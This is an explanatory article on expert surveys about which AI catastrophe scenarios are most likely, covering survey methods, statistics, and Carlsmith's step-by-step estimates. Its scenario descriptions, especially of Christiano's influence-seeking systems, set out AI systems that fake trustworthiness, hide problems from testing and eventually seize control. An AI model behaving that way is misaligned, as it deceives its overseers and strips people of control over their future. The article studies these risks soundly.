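# Expert surveys on which AI catastrophe scenarios are most likely

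## What it means to ask experts which catastrophe is most likely

Researchers have polled experts about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1970s, and much more often since 2012. Most of these polls concern the probability of a very bad outcome. In a smaller number of surveys since 2020, researchers have asked what kind of catastrophe AI would lead to if it led to one. The possibilities include AI systems escaping human control, a war between states that AI provoked or made worse, a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen, and a faction using AI to seize a country permanently. How likely a catastrophe is and which kind is most likely are separate judgements. Two experts who both put the total risk at 10% may disagree about which catastrophe is most likely, while two who both choose loss of control may put the total risk at 1% and 50%.

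The total risk may be enough for someone deciding whether AI risk deserves attention at all, but it is little help in choosing what to work on, because different scenarios need different remedies. Better methods for keeping an AI system to its developers' goals would not stop a government from using an obedient system to entrench itself. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes bioterrorism harder but does not slow an arms race. It is hard to set priorities without some view of how likely each scenario is, though a funder also has to consider how many people already work on it and whether more work would help.

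There is little data on which AI catastrophe scenarios experts find most plausible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), itself a survey of AI experts, lists the lack of such data among the gaps in earlier work. This slightly overstates the gap, since a 2020 survey had already compared five scenarios, though it questioned only specialists in AI safety and governance. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, came to regret taking part in a large survey of AI researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey dwelt on human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would come about. Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. The two positions are compatible,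 because Grace wanted to measure concern about the overall risk, which doesn't require specifying a mechanism.

### Terms

A risk scenario, sometimes called a "threat model", is a description of how AI could lead to catastrophe. The description must be specific enough for respondents to compare it with other scenarios, and "AI goes badly wrong" is too vague for that.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explained the problem in November 2026 by distinguishing being intelligent from wanting what people want (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Misalignment can be trivial, as when a chatbot flatters its users because flattery earned high ratings in training. AI takeover is the extreme case, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. In a human takeover, by contrast,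 a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting power, and the AI may do exactly as it is told.

Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose the ability to shape their own future. An AI takeover would cause it, but so might people and firms gradually handing over decisions until they cannot take them back. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. These terms overlap only partly. A takeover could leave everyone alive, and a nuclear war that AI set off could kill everyone even if no AI system were misaligned.

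Survey questions often combine several of these outcomes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reprints a question that 1,321 AI researchers answered in 2023, which asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity as a whole. An answer of 10% doesn't show whether the respondent assigned nearly all of that probability to extinction or to disempowerment.

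### Conditional probability

An unconditional probability is the chance that something happens, all things considered. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Respondents to a scenario survey often give the conditional kind: they suppose that an AI catastrophe has occurred and divide 100% among the ways it could have come about. To get back to an unconditional figure, one multiplies:

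P(scenario) = P(catastrophe) × P(scenario, given catastrophe)

A hypothetical expert sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and gives AI takeover a 30% share of it. That expert's unconditional probability of a catastrophe through takeover is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%. A second expert puts catastrophe at only 2% but gives takeover a 60% share, for an unconditional probability of 1.2%. The second expert gives takeover twice the share but considers a takeover catastrophe one-fifth as likely. Asking for shares lets sceptics and pessimists answer the same question, but readers can't tell from shares alone how likely each expert thinks a catastrophe is.

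The arithmetic also requires each catastrophe to belong to only one scenario, but a real one may fit several. If states rush out unsafe systems during a war and those systems take over, respondents need a rule for which scenario to count. Kauk's questionnaire, for instance, includes an instruction to pick the most important driver when causes interact.

### Averages and spread

Suppose five experts give one scenario probabilities of 4%, 6%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 10%. The mean is the sum divided by five, which is 20%, and four of the five experts gave that figure or less. The 60% answer accounts for most of the mean. If that expert moved to 90%, the mean would rise to 26% and the median would stay at 10%. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so when most answers are low, any outliers are high and pull the mean above the median. The 2023 answers that Kauk reanalyses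 show this pattern, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Two other figures describe how far apart the answers are. The interquartile range is the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list. Here those answers are 6% and 20%, so the range is 14 percentage points. The size of the highest answer, 60%, doesn't affect it. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the answers from their mean. Here the distances are 16, 14, 10, 0 and 40 points, which average 16.

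Spread matters more for scenario rankings than for most polls, because averages can hide a disagreement completely. In this invented case each of three experts has a strong favourite:

| | AI takeover | War | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Expert C | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

None of the experts thinks the three scenarios are equally likely, but someone who saw only the bottom two rows would conclude that they do. Although each expert's shares add up to 100%, the medians do not, because each column's median is calculated separately.

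### Kinds of answer

Survey designers do not always collect probabilities, and a change of format can by itself change the ranking (a framing effect).

Survey designers who want probabilities have to say what counts as the event. One way is to set a number of deaths or a size of loss above which an event is a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. A financial crash could exceed the loss threshold without killing anyone, so a 10% chance of catastrophe in this sense is a different claim from a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. The answer format also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, adapted the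 2023 question but offered ranges instead of a blank. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, which the paper treats as 50%. It lists the use of ranges among several reasons for caution in comparing the audience with the AI researchers, who could write in any number.

Experts can rate a risk more easily in words than as a numerical probability, but verbal ratings are harder to use. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists by the AI researcher Donald Michie. One question asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. These answers are hard to compare because one scientist may have used "substantial"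 to mean a 5% risk and another to mean 40%.

Other designers have respondents pick from a list. In a survey on national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, 72% of respondents put adversarial misuse of AI among their top three concerns, according to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. The list was of threats to the United States, so the result does not show that those respondents think misuse the likeliest road to extinction. Picks also throw away the margin. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, with no human experts involved, and had each choose exactly one primary cause from four. Loss of control over AI took 88% of the answers and malicious use 0%. A zero of that kind is compatible with every model treating misuse as a serious second or third possibility. (Kauk thinks the answers probably echo training data, published expert polls included, so they are poor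 evidence about the risk itself.)

Free-text questions let experts name scenarios that the list leaves out, but the answers are hard to count. They are often paired with a catch-all "other scenarios" option. Some organisers ask whether a given scenario should receive more or less money and effort. This question is closest to the practical decision, but the answers depend on how neglected a scenario is as well as how likely it is. An expert may answer "less" for the scenario that seems most probable, because enough people already work on it.

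### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The usual starting point for modern surveys is one that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like ability), members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31%) replied.

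Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they assigned 18% to existential catastrophe. These probabilities are conditional on the technology existing, which is a much weaker assumption than that a catastrophe has happened.

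The 18% depends heavily on who was surveyed. Participants in the general intelligence conferences gave 24% and those in the philosophy conference 18%, while the most cited authors gave 8% and the Greek association 6%. The general intelligence group supplied 72 of the 170 replies and the most cited authors only 29. These percentages are means, and the median was probably lower. On a related question, about the chance of machines far surpassing humans within two years of the first human-level machines, the same respondents had a mean of 19% and a median of 10%.

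Experts who don't answer a survey may hold different views from those who do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey and told them the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 other non-respondents by personal email and got three replies, too few to settle whether the two groups differed, and they compared those replies only on when the technology would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* raises the same concern about this survey and a later one, since the least speculative-minded experts may find the whole issue stupid and not respond.

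The survey's main limitation for studying scenarios, though, is that it grouped all terrible outcomes into one answer option. A philosopher who expected a superintelligent system to escape control and an engineer who expected an automated war would have entered their estimates under the same option. Michie's poll, forty years earlier, had named a specific route to catastrophe, although it offered only that one.

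### A survey and a single expert's warning

The public hears about AI catastrophe from individual experts as well as from surveys, which are a different sort of evidence. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Opening a lecture series in Toronto on 9 November, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge on Earth and a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down.

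Few survey respondents are as specific as Christiano, who named one scenario, said what would count as its happening, set a deadline and assumed no slowdown. That last condition is easy to overlook. Two months earlier, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, had estimated the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. The 15% was an all-things-considered estimate that accounted for any slowdown, while the later even-odds estimate assumed none, so the difference between them doesn't show how much Christiano's view changed. Christiano also described the September numbers as subjective beliefs, neither precise nor stable.

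In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from 16 November (Patel, 2026), Christiano described the risk of takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The next day, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported this comparison as an estimate. September's 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms, so it is hard to say how far the number moved, although Constantin reports new reasons for alarm, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) led with another line from the lectures, about the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That line ranks AI accidents against cancer and heart disease, but not against an AI-driven war.

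A statement like Christiano's, however careful, doesn't show how many other experts agree with it. A survey would give Christiano's answer the same weight as that of a respondent who first thought about takeover while filling in the form. Some readers will think this wastes expertise. Others will reply that people who spend a career on a danger were mostly worried about it before they started, and that counting each expert's answer equally is the only way to avoid hearing from them alone.

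## The 2020 and 2021 surveys of AI safety researchers

By 2020 the small field of AI safety had several competing accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and nobody knew which of them its researchers found most plausible. Critics had attacked the original scenarios, by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and most of the alternatives existed only as blog posts. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed the field's researchers on this question in August 2020 and published a summary of the answers the following June, in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). The respondents did not agree on which scenario was most likely and had little confidence in their own estimates.

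### Who answered and what they had to assume

The questionnaire went to 135 people, of whom 75 (56%) replied. Some recipients were independent researchers, and the rest worked at organisations including the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Mila, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, AI Impacts, the Partnership on AI and the funder Open Philanthropy.

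Everyone on the list had chosen to work on AI safety or governance, so their answers don't show what machine learning researchers in general believe. They also answered more than two years before ChatGPT came out. But most of them had probably come across the scenarios before, and Clarke and colleagues told them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred. The questionnaire defined existential catastrophe in the usual way, following Bostrom. "Due to AI" meant that humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This covers catastrophes that an AI system itself causes and catastrophes that would not have happened without AI. It also covers a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that humanity falls permanently and drastically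 short of what it could have achieved.

The three researchers also asked about the total risk. The median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 10% overall and 5% within the next 50 years. The means were 23% and 12%. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and had read the unpublished full results, reported that individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%, and that the typical estimate rose to about 25% for a world without a directed effort to prevent catastrophe. Alexander also described the 10% as the chance that unaligned AI causes human extinction, which is too narrow because the figure includes wars, misuse and catastrophes that everyone survives.

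### The five scenarios

Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios that had been discussed most. They gave each a short description and a reference to the book, essay or report it came from.

One scenario is called "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's 2014 book. A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the resulting future contains very little of what people value. The scenario requires fast progress because slow progress would give rivals time to build systems that are nearly as good. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why progress might be fast. AI systems slightly above human level could speed up work on their successors, or a modest increase in spending on computing power might produce a very large increase in intelligence. A respondent who expects many AI systems to take over together, or one system to do it over decades,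 should assign that probability to another scenario.

Two scenarios come from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which offers them in place of the stock image of a powerful, malicious AI system taking its makers by surprise. Part 1 is about goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error works well when the result is quick to check, such as whether a message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not for helping Bob decide whether Alice would make society better. Machine learning allows far more trial and error than people could manage, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of task. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime may suppress the reports, and a company that uses it to raise profits may manipulate its customers and regulators. People can fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning,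 AI systems with measurable targets take over the fixes too, and people lose control over where society is heading. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

Part 2 is about AI systems that seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of ways for a system to behave and keeps whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence for its own ends will score well too, because performing well gets it more responsibility. Stricter tests may not remove such systems, since they also reward the systems that are best at seeming trustworthy. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which suggests that training could produce them often. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated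 enough to fake them.

If influence-seeking systems become widespread, they behave well for as long as that serves their interests. It no longer does once society relies on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many more. In the survey's version of the scenario, humans end up extinct or without any influence over the future.

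In the war scenario, developments in AI make a war between humans worse. The catastrophe would not have happened without those developments, but its immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear weapons. For details, the questionnaire referred respondents to *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from FHI. Slides for a talk by Dafoe list some of the mechanisms. Nuclear deterrence requires each side to be able to strike back after an attack. If AI-assisted intelligence, drones and cyberattacks allowed one side to find and destroy the other's weapons first, both would have a reason to strike early in a crisis. Automated systems could also escalate a conflict by themselves.

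The fifth scenario, misuse, covers intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors, and its description refers to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Examples in Astral Codex Ten include terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons, a dictatorship that uses AI to predict and crush dissent forever, and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. The last two are human takeovers, which were not a separate scenario in 2020. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, a later report that drew on the survey, defines misuse more broadly as all existential risk from human decisions rather than from autonomous AI, which also includes the war scenario.

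The descriptions contain rules for some cases that fit two scenarios. Part 1 excludes any catastrophe in which the superintelligence scenario or part 2 also occurs. The misuse scenario excludes misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI. No explicit rule separates war from part 2, although Christiano named conflict between states as a likely trigger for the collapse in part 2. Only respondents who read closely could work out which of the two applied, because the war scenario requires that humans deliberately cause the catastrophe.

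Everything else went under "other scenarios". A commenter on *What failure looks like* had already listed some possibilities that don't fit the five scenarios well. In one, AI-powered propaganda leaves everyone effectively insane. In another, groups of people leave to colonise space and each build a different flawed utopia with AI help. In a third, AI systems lock in a mistaken version of human values.

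### How respondents divided the probability

The averages hardly separate the five scenarios:

| | Each of the five named scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10–12.5% | 20% |
| Mean | 15–18% | 25% |

This surprised Alexander, who had expected war and misuse to rank above more speculative scenarios such as superintelligence, if only because people could destroy themselves with AI's help before those scenarios arose.

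Individual answers were much further apart. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Yet 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two and 64% to at least three. Clarke and colleagues infer that most respondents thought at least one scenario quite unlikely. The 96% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an even split among six options gives each only 16.7%, and mild preferences will push at least one down to 10%. Their stricter cut-off is more informative, with 77% giving 5% or less to at least one scenario and 51% to at least two.

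For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers fell between 5% and 20%. This interquartile range of 15 percentage points was the narrowest of the six options, and the widest was 31 points. The mean for superintelligence was at least 15%, so a minority gave it a much higher probability. If the answers in the lower three quarters were spread evenly between the known cut-offs, those quarters averaged roughly 2.5%, 8% and 15.5%. The top quarter must then have averaged roughly 34% to 46% to bring the overall mean to between 15% and 18%.

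The mean absolute deviations ran from 9 to 18 points, and Clarke and colleagues give a benchmark for judging them. Suppose the respondents form six equal camps, each certain of a different option. For any one scenario, a sixth of the answers are 100% and the rest are 0%, so the mean is 16.7%. The believers are 83.3 points from the mean and everyone else is 16.7 points from it. The average distance is:

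(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) = 13.9 + 13.9 ≈ 28 points

Complete agreement would give a deviation of zero. The observed deviations are between about a third and two-thirds of what total polarisation would produce, and the 13-point deviation for superintelligence is a little under half.

If respondents split into six less extreme camps, each giving its favourite about 56% and every other option about 9%, the average distance from the mean would be 13 points. The real answers won't have split so neatly, but they involve this amount of disagreement. The benchmark suits the five named scenarios better than the catch-all, because the largest possible deviation depends on the mean. For a mean *m*, written as a fraction, it is 2*m*(1 − *m*). A mean of 25% allows 37.5 points, so a deviation of 18 points would be less striking for "other scenarios" than for the rest.

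Individual respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, meaning they had picked their answers at random, to 6, meaning they were as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die. Some of the variation between respondents may therefore be noise. A researcher who wrote 10% for war might have written 20% a week later without having changed their mind about anything.

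### The three misalignment scenarios together

Superintelligence and both parts of Christiano's essay are about misaligned AI systems gaining control of the future. The median respondent's total for the three was 50%. Yet none of them had a median above 12.5%, and three times 12.5% is only 37.5%. The figures are consistent, because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. Three invented respondents show how this can happen:

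| | Superintelligence | Part 2 | Part 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Respondent C | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% |

All three respondents give misalignment half of the probability, but each thinks a different scenario is most likely. The one high estimate in each scenario's column raises the mean but not the median, and the scenario means add up to the mean total. The survey's own means for these scenarios are 15% to 18% each, so they add up to between 45% and 54%, close to the median total.

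The five scenarios nearly tie partly because the list splits misalignment into three entries and gives war and misuse one each. For someone choosing between work on misalignment and work on preventing war, the relevant comparison is 50% against 10–12.5%. Still, at least half of the respondents gave misalignment no more than 50%, even though the field spent most of its discussion on it.

Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, asked below the published summary whether respondents who gave one of these scenarios a high share tended to give the others a high share as well. Clarke replied with the correlation for each pair of scenarios and said that only some of them were correlated, and weakly. Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger if respondents had also rated scenarios they had barely thought about.

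Zero is not quite the right baseline for these correlations, because shares that add up to 100% compete with one another. Suppose the answers for each of *n* options have the same variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two options. The total never varies, so its variance is zero:

*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² = 0, which gives ρ = −1/(*n* − 1)

With six options, the average correlation between scenarios has to be −0.2, whatever people believe. A weak negative correlation between two scenarios may therefore reflect only the survey format, and a correlation of zero may hide a mild tendency to believe in both. Even so, if the field were split between one camp that expected misalignment and another that expected human conflict, Clarke should have found a stronger negative correlation.

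According to Astral Codex Ten, people in governance and policy gave slightly more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers worried slightly more about failures to make AI systems pursue the right goals. Alexander, reading from the graphs in the full results, put the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%.

### The label "Superintelligence" and the fall in its share

The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. They had become less convinced of a scenario in which a single system with hostile goals rises quickly, but they may have been as worried as ever about superintelligent AI in general. The scenario's label makes this result easier to misread. Bostrom's book describes many scenarios, and Clarke and colleagues came to think it was a mistake to name this one after it.

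Clarke and colleagues also caution that respondents may have lowered the estimate because they had come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, not because a fast rise seemed less plausible. Almost all of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Somebody who joined the field in 2014 would have known one detailed scenario then and at least five by 2020, so the first scenario's share of the probability was likely to shrink even if they never found a flaw in Bostrom's argument. The 69% figure also depends on respondents' memory of their earlier views and doesn't show how much those views changed.

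The catch-all raises a similar difficulty. Its 20% median is the highest of any option, but it covers a collection of scenarios, and no single one need be as likely as war or misuse. Most of the scenarios that some respondents described had no public write-up, and the rest had received less attention than the named five. Clarke and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for new scenarios and work out the neglected ones in more detail. The result supports this, since the median respondent assigned a fifth of the risk to scenarios that researchers have hardly described.

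### Objections and replies

Below a copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* on another forum, a reader objected to its definition of a catastrophe due to AI. The reader imagined that nobody has built human-level AI by 2050, and that a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe that an aligned AI would have prevented. The survey's definition counts this catastrophe as due to AI, because humanity could have avoided it by developing AI differently. The reply was that the researchers had intended to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. Their best guess was that few respondents had thought of them and that the effect on the results was small. But Daniel Filan, who had taken part, remembered being unsure whether to count them.

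Another reader objected to combining the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little, since the remedies are so different. The researchers replied that in both cases different decisions about AI would have saved humanity, and that they had asked what goes wrong, not what to do about it. (Organisers of a 2026 poll of AI safety leaders asked directly where more work was needed.) The reply is fair, but the ranking still has a problem, because a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI doesn't fit the war scenario, which requires that AI made the war worse. Anyone who counted such a war would have had to enter it under "other scenarios", which may explain some of that 20%.

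The researchers tested the questions on about ten people, who talked through their reasoning as they filled in the form. The testers disagreed about whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive, and one would ask for a change that the next would ask to have reversed. Several respondents later pointed out that the final scenarios overlapped. If each respondent's six answers had added up to 100%, the six means would have too, but the published means add up to between 100% and 115%. Rounding may explain part of any excess, and overlap may explain more. The instruction to skip unfamiliar scenarios may also have raised the total, because people who have spent hours on a scenario are probably more inclined to take it seriously.

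In 2023 a reader, Maxime Riche, tried to derive priorities from the shares by matching each scenario to a field of work. On these assumptions, work on cooperation was half as important as work on the hard version of AI alignment, before considering how neglected or tractable each field was. Clarke doubted that the survey could support such conclusions, because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and some kinds of cooperation would make both war and misalignment less likely. Riche replied that the overlap between the misalignment scenarios and the other two seemed small, and that uncertainty is itself a reason to spread effort across several risks. Riche has a point about uncertainty. Without better numbers, the survey is a reason not to put all effort into one scenario, even if it can't support an exact ratio such as two to one.

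The three researchers published only an abbreviated version and offered the full results to people who asked and explained why they wanted them. They had promised respondents that nobody else would see the raw answers, which later stopped them from bringing in help with the analysis. They also had not registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it easier to find patterns that arose by chance. This matters little for a median or a quartile but more for the choice of which patterns to report, which outsiders can't check without the data.

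Clarke later thought that the questions had been too specific for such vague concepts. Two people can agree on a description of a scenario while imagining different events, and the researchers then average their answers without noticing. One commenter on Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, for example, complained that its phrasing led readers to believe that no robot armies seize control in its scenarios, and that a Vox article had taken "influence" to mean persuading people when Christiano meant power more generally. Clarke recommended alternatives including more free-text questions and interviews. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, conducted partly to capture ideas too ill-defined for the format of earlier surveys.

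### Bensinger's survey of May 2021

Shortly before Clarke and colleagues published their summary, Bensinger asked much of the same community two questions about the size of the risk. He sent the survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, or who had recently left OpenAI. Of these, 44 (38%) replied between 3 and 26 May 2021.

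Respondents to both questions estimated how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first question, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". A note explained that the comparison was with a similar world that had put an enormous effort into technical safety, for instance ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before human-level AI arrived. In the second question, the cause was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", so the answers are close to estimates of the total existential risk from misalignment.

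Bensinger published the anonymised answers, so the quartiles can be calculated. This report leaves out one respondent, who gave ranges instead of single numbers.

| | Too little technical safety research | AI not doing what its deployers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | 30% | 40% |
| Quartiles | 10% and about 50% | 15% and about 62% |
| Lowest and highest | 1.9% and 98% | 2% and 98% |

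Even the middle half of the answers to the second question spans nearly 50 percentage points. Respondents' views ranged from seeing misalignment as a remote danger to thinking it was almost certain to ruin the future.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe through unsolved technical problems. In 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents who best fitted that description (58%) gave a probability above 10% in answer to the first question.

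Some respondents commented that their numbers were uncertain or depended on how they read the question. One, who answered 68% and 63%, wrote that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. Another answered 50% to the second question but thought the most plausible narrow reading would justify only about 15%. A third could not tell whether "drastically less" included a wonderful future that could have been far better, and gave 20% as a compromise between the two readings.

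These answers are hard to reconcile with those from 2020. Clarke and colleagues asked about every kind of AI catastrophe, including war and misuse, and the median answer was 10%. Bensinger's second question covered only misalignment, so its median should have been lower, but it was 30%.

Differences in who replied explain part of the gap. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a mean of 80% on the second question, compared with 21% for the six from OpenAI. Of the people who named an employer, five of 27 named MIRI in 2021, compared with one of 43 in 2020. Removing the five lowers the overall mean from 40% to 35% and leaves the median at 30%, so they can't explain the whole gap, though some of those who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI.

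The wording probably contributed as well. A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds like a more ordinary event than an existential catastrophe, even if the two phrases were meant to describe nearly the same thing. The 2020 form also offered a list of percentages with far more choices below 10% than above 90%, while Bensinger's left a blank. Bensinger suggested that respondents may also have been influenced by knowing the survey came from someone at MIRI who thought the risk was high. Social pressure can also push answers down. One participant in the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to something that respected colleagues might put at 10%, but reported their true estimate anyway.

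### Combining the two surveys

Multiplying a total risk by the 2020 shares gives a rough unconditional probability for each scenario. The total can come from the 2020 survey itself (10%) or from Bensinger's second question (30%):

| | Median share in 2020 | With a total of 10% | With a total of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five named scenarios | 10–12.5% | 1–1.25% | 3–3.75% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 2% | 6% |
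| The three misalignment scenarios together | 50% | 5% | 15% |

The right-hand column treats Bensinger's figure as the risk from all AI catastrophes, which it isn't. If 30% is the risk from misalignment alone, and misalignment makes up half of the total risk, as the 2020 respondents thought, then the total is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 60%, six times those respondents' median estimate. The column is more useful for showing how much each scenario's probability depends on the assumed total than for estimating those probabilities.

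Multiplying averages can mislead even when both surveys ask about the same thing, because pessimists may divide the risk differently from optimists. If one researcher puts the total risk at 80% and attributes 60% of it to misalignment, and another says 2% and 10%, their unconditional estimates for misalignment are 48% and 0.2%, with a mean of 24.1%. Multiplying the mean total (41%) by the mean share (35%) gives only 14.4%. Clarke and colleagues asked the same people for totals and shares, so they could multiply the two for each respondent, but their published summary doesn't include this calculation.

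## Estimates for each step of a takeover scenario

Respondents to the 2020 survey gave one estimate for each scenario as a whole. Between 2021 and 2023, other researchers broke scenarios into steps and collected an estimate for each step. These estimates are several years old, but unlike a single estimate for a whole scenario, they show at which step people start to disagree.

The technique comes from risk analysis. An early use in AI, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) by Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett, borrows the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to a failure. If a catastrophe requires a whole chain of steps, its probability is:

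P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

A forecaster who gives each of four steps a 70% probability can multiply them to get 24% for the whole chain. This only works if each estimate assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that proponents of step-by-step scenarios think these scenarios force critics to say which step is implausible. Sceptics warn that a story can be implausible even if each step sounds plausible.

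### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example is by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy at the time. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined the worry that power is useful for almost any goal, so that capable AI systems with the wrong goals would have a reason to take it from people. The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over humans. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (for "advanced, planning, strategically aware") and gives six premises about what will happen by 2070:

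| Premise | Estimate, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
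| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two estimates of 40% lower the overall probability the most. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expected developers to struggle to control the objectives of systems trained on measurable behaviour. But a system with imperfect objectives can still be safe if it behaves well in the situations it actually meets. Testing might expose most problems before deployment unless the system hid them, and liability and regulation would discourage developers from taking risks.

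On disempowerment, Carlsmith pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control. Serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international bans, just as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. These responses might fail if AI capabilities grew too fast for society to learn from its mistakes, or if safer systems cost so much more that cautious developers fell behind.

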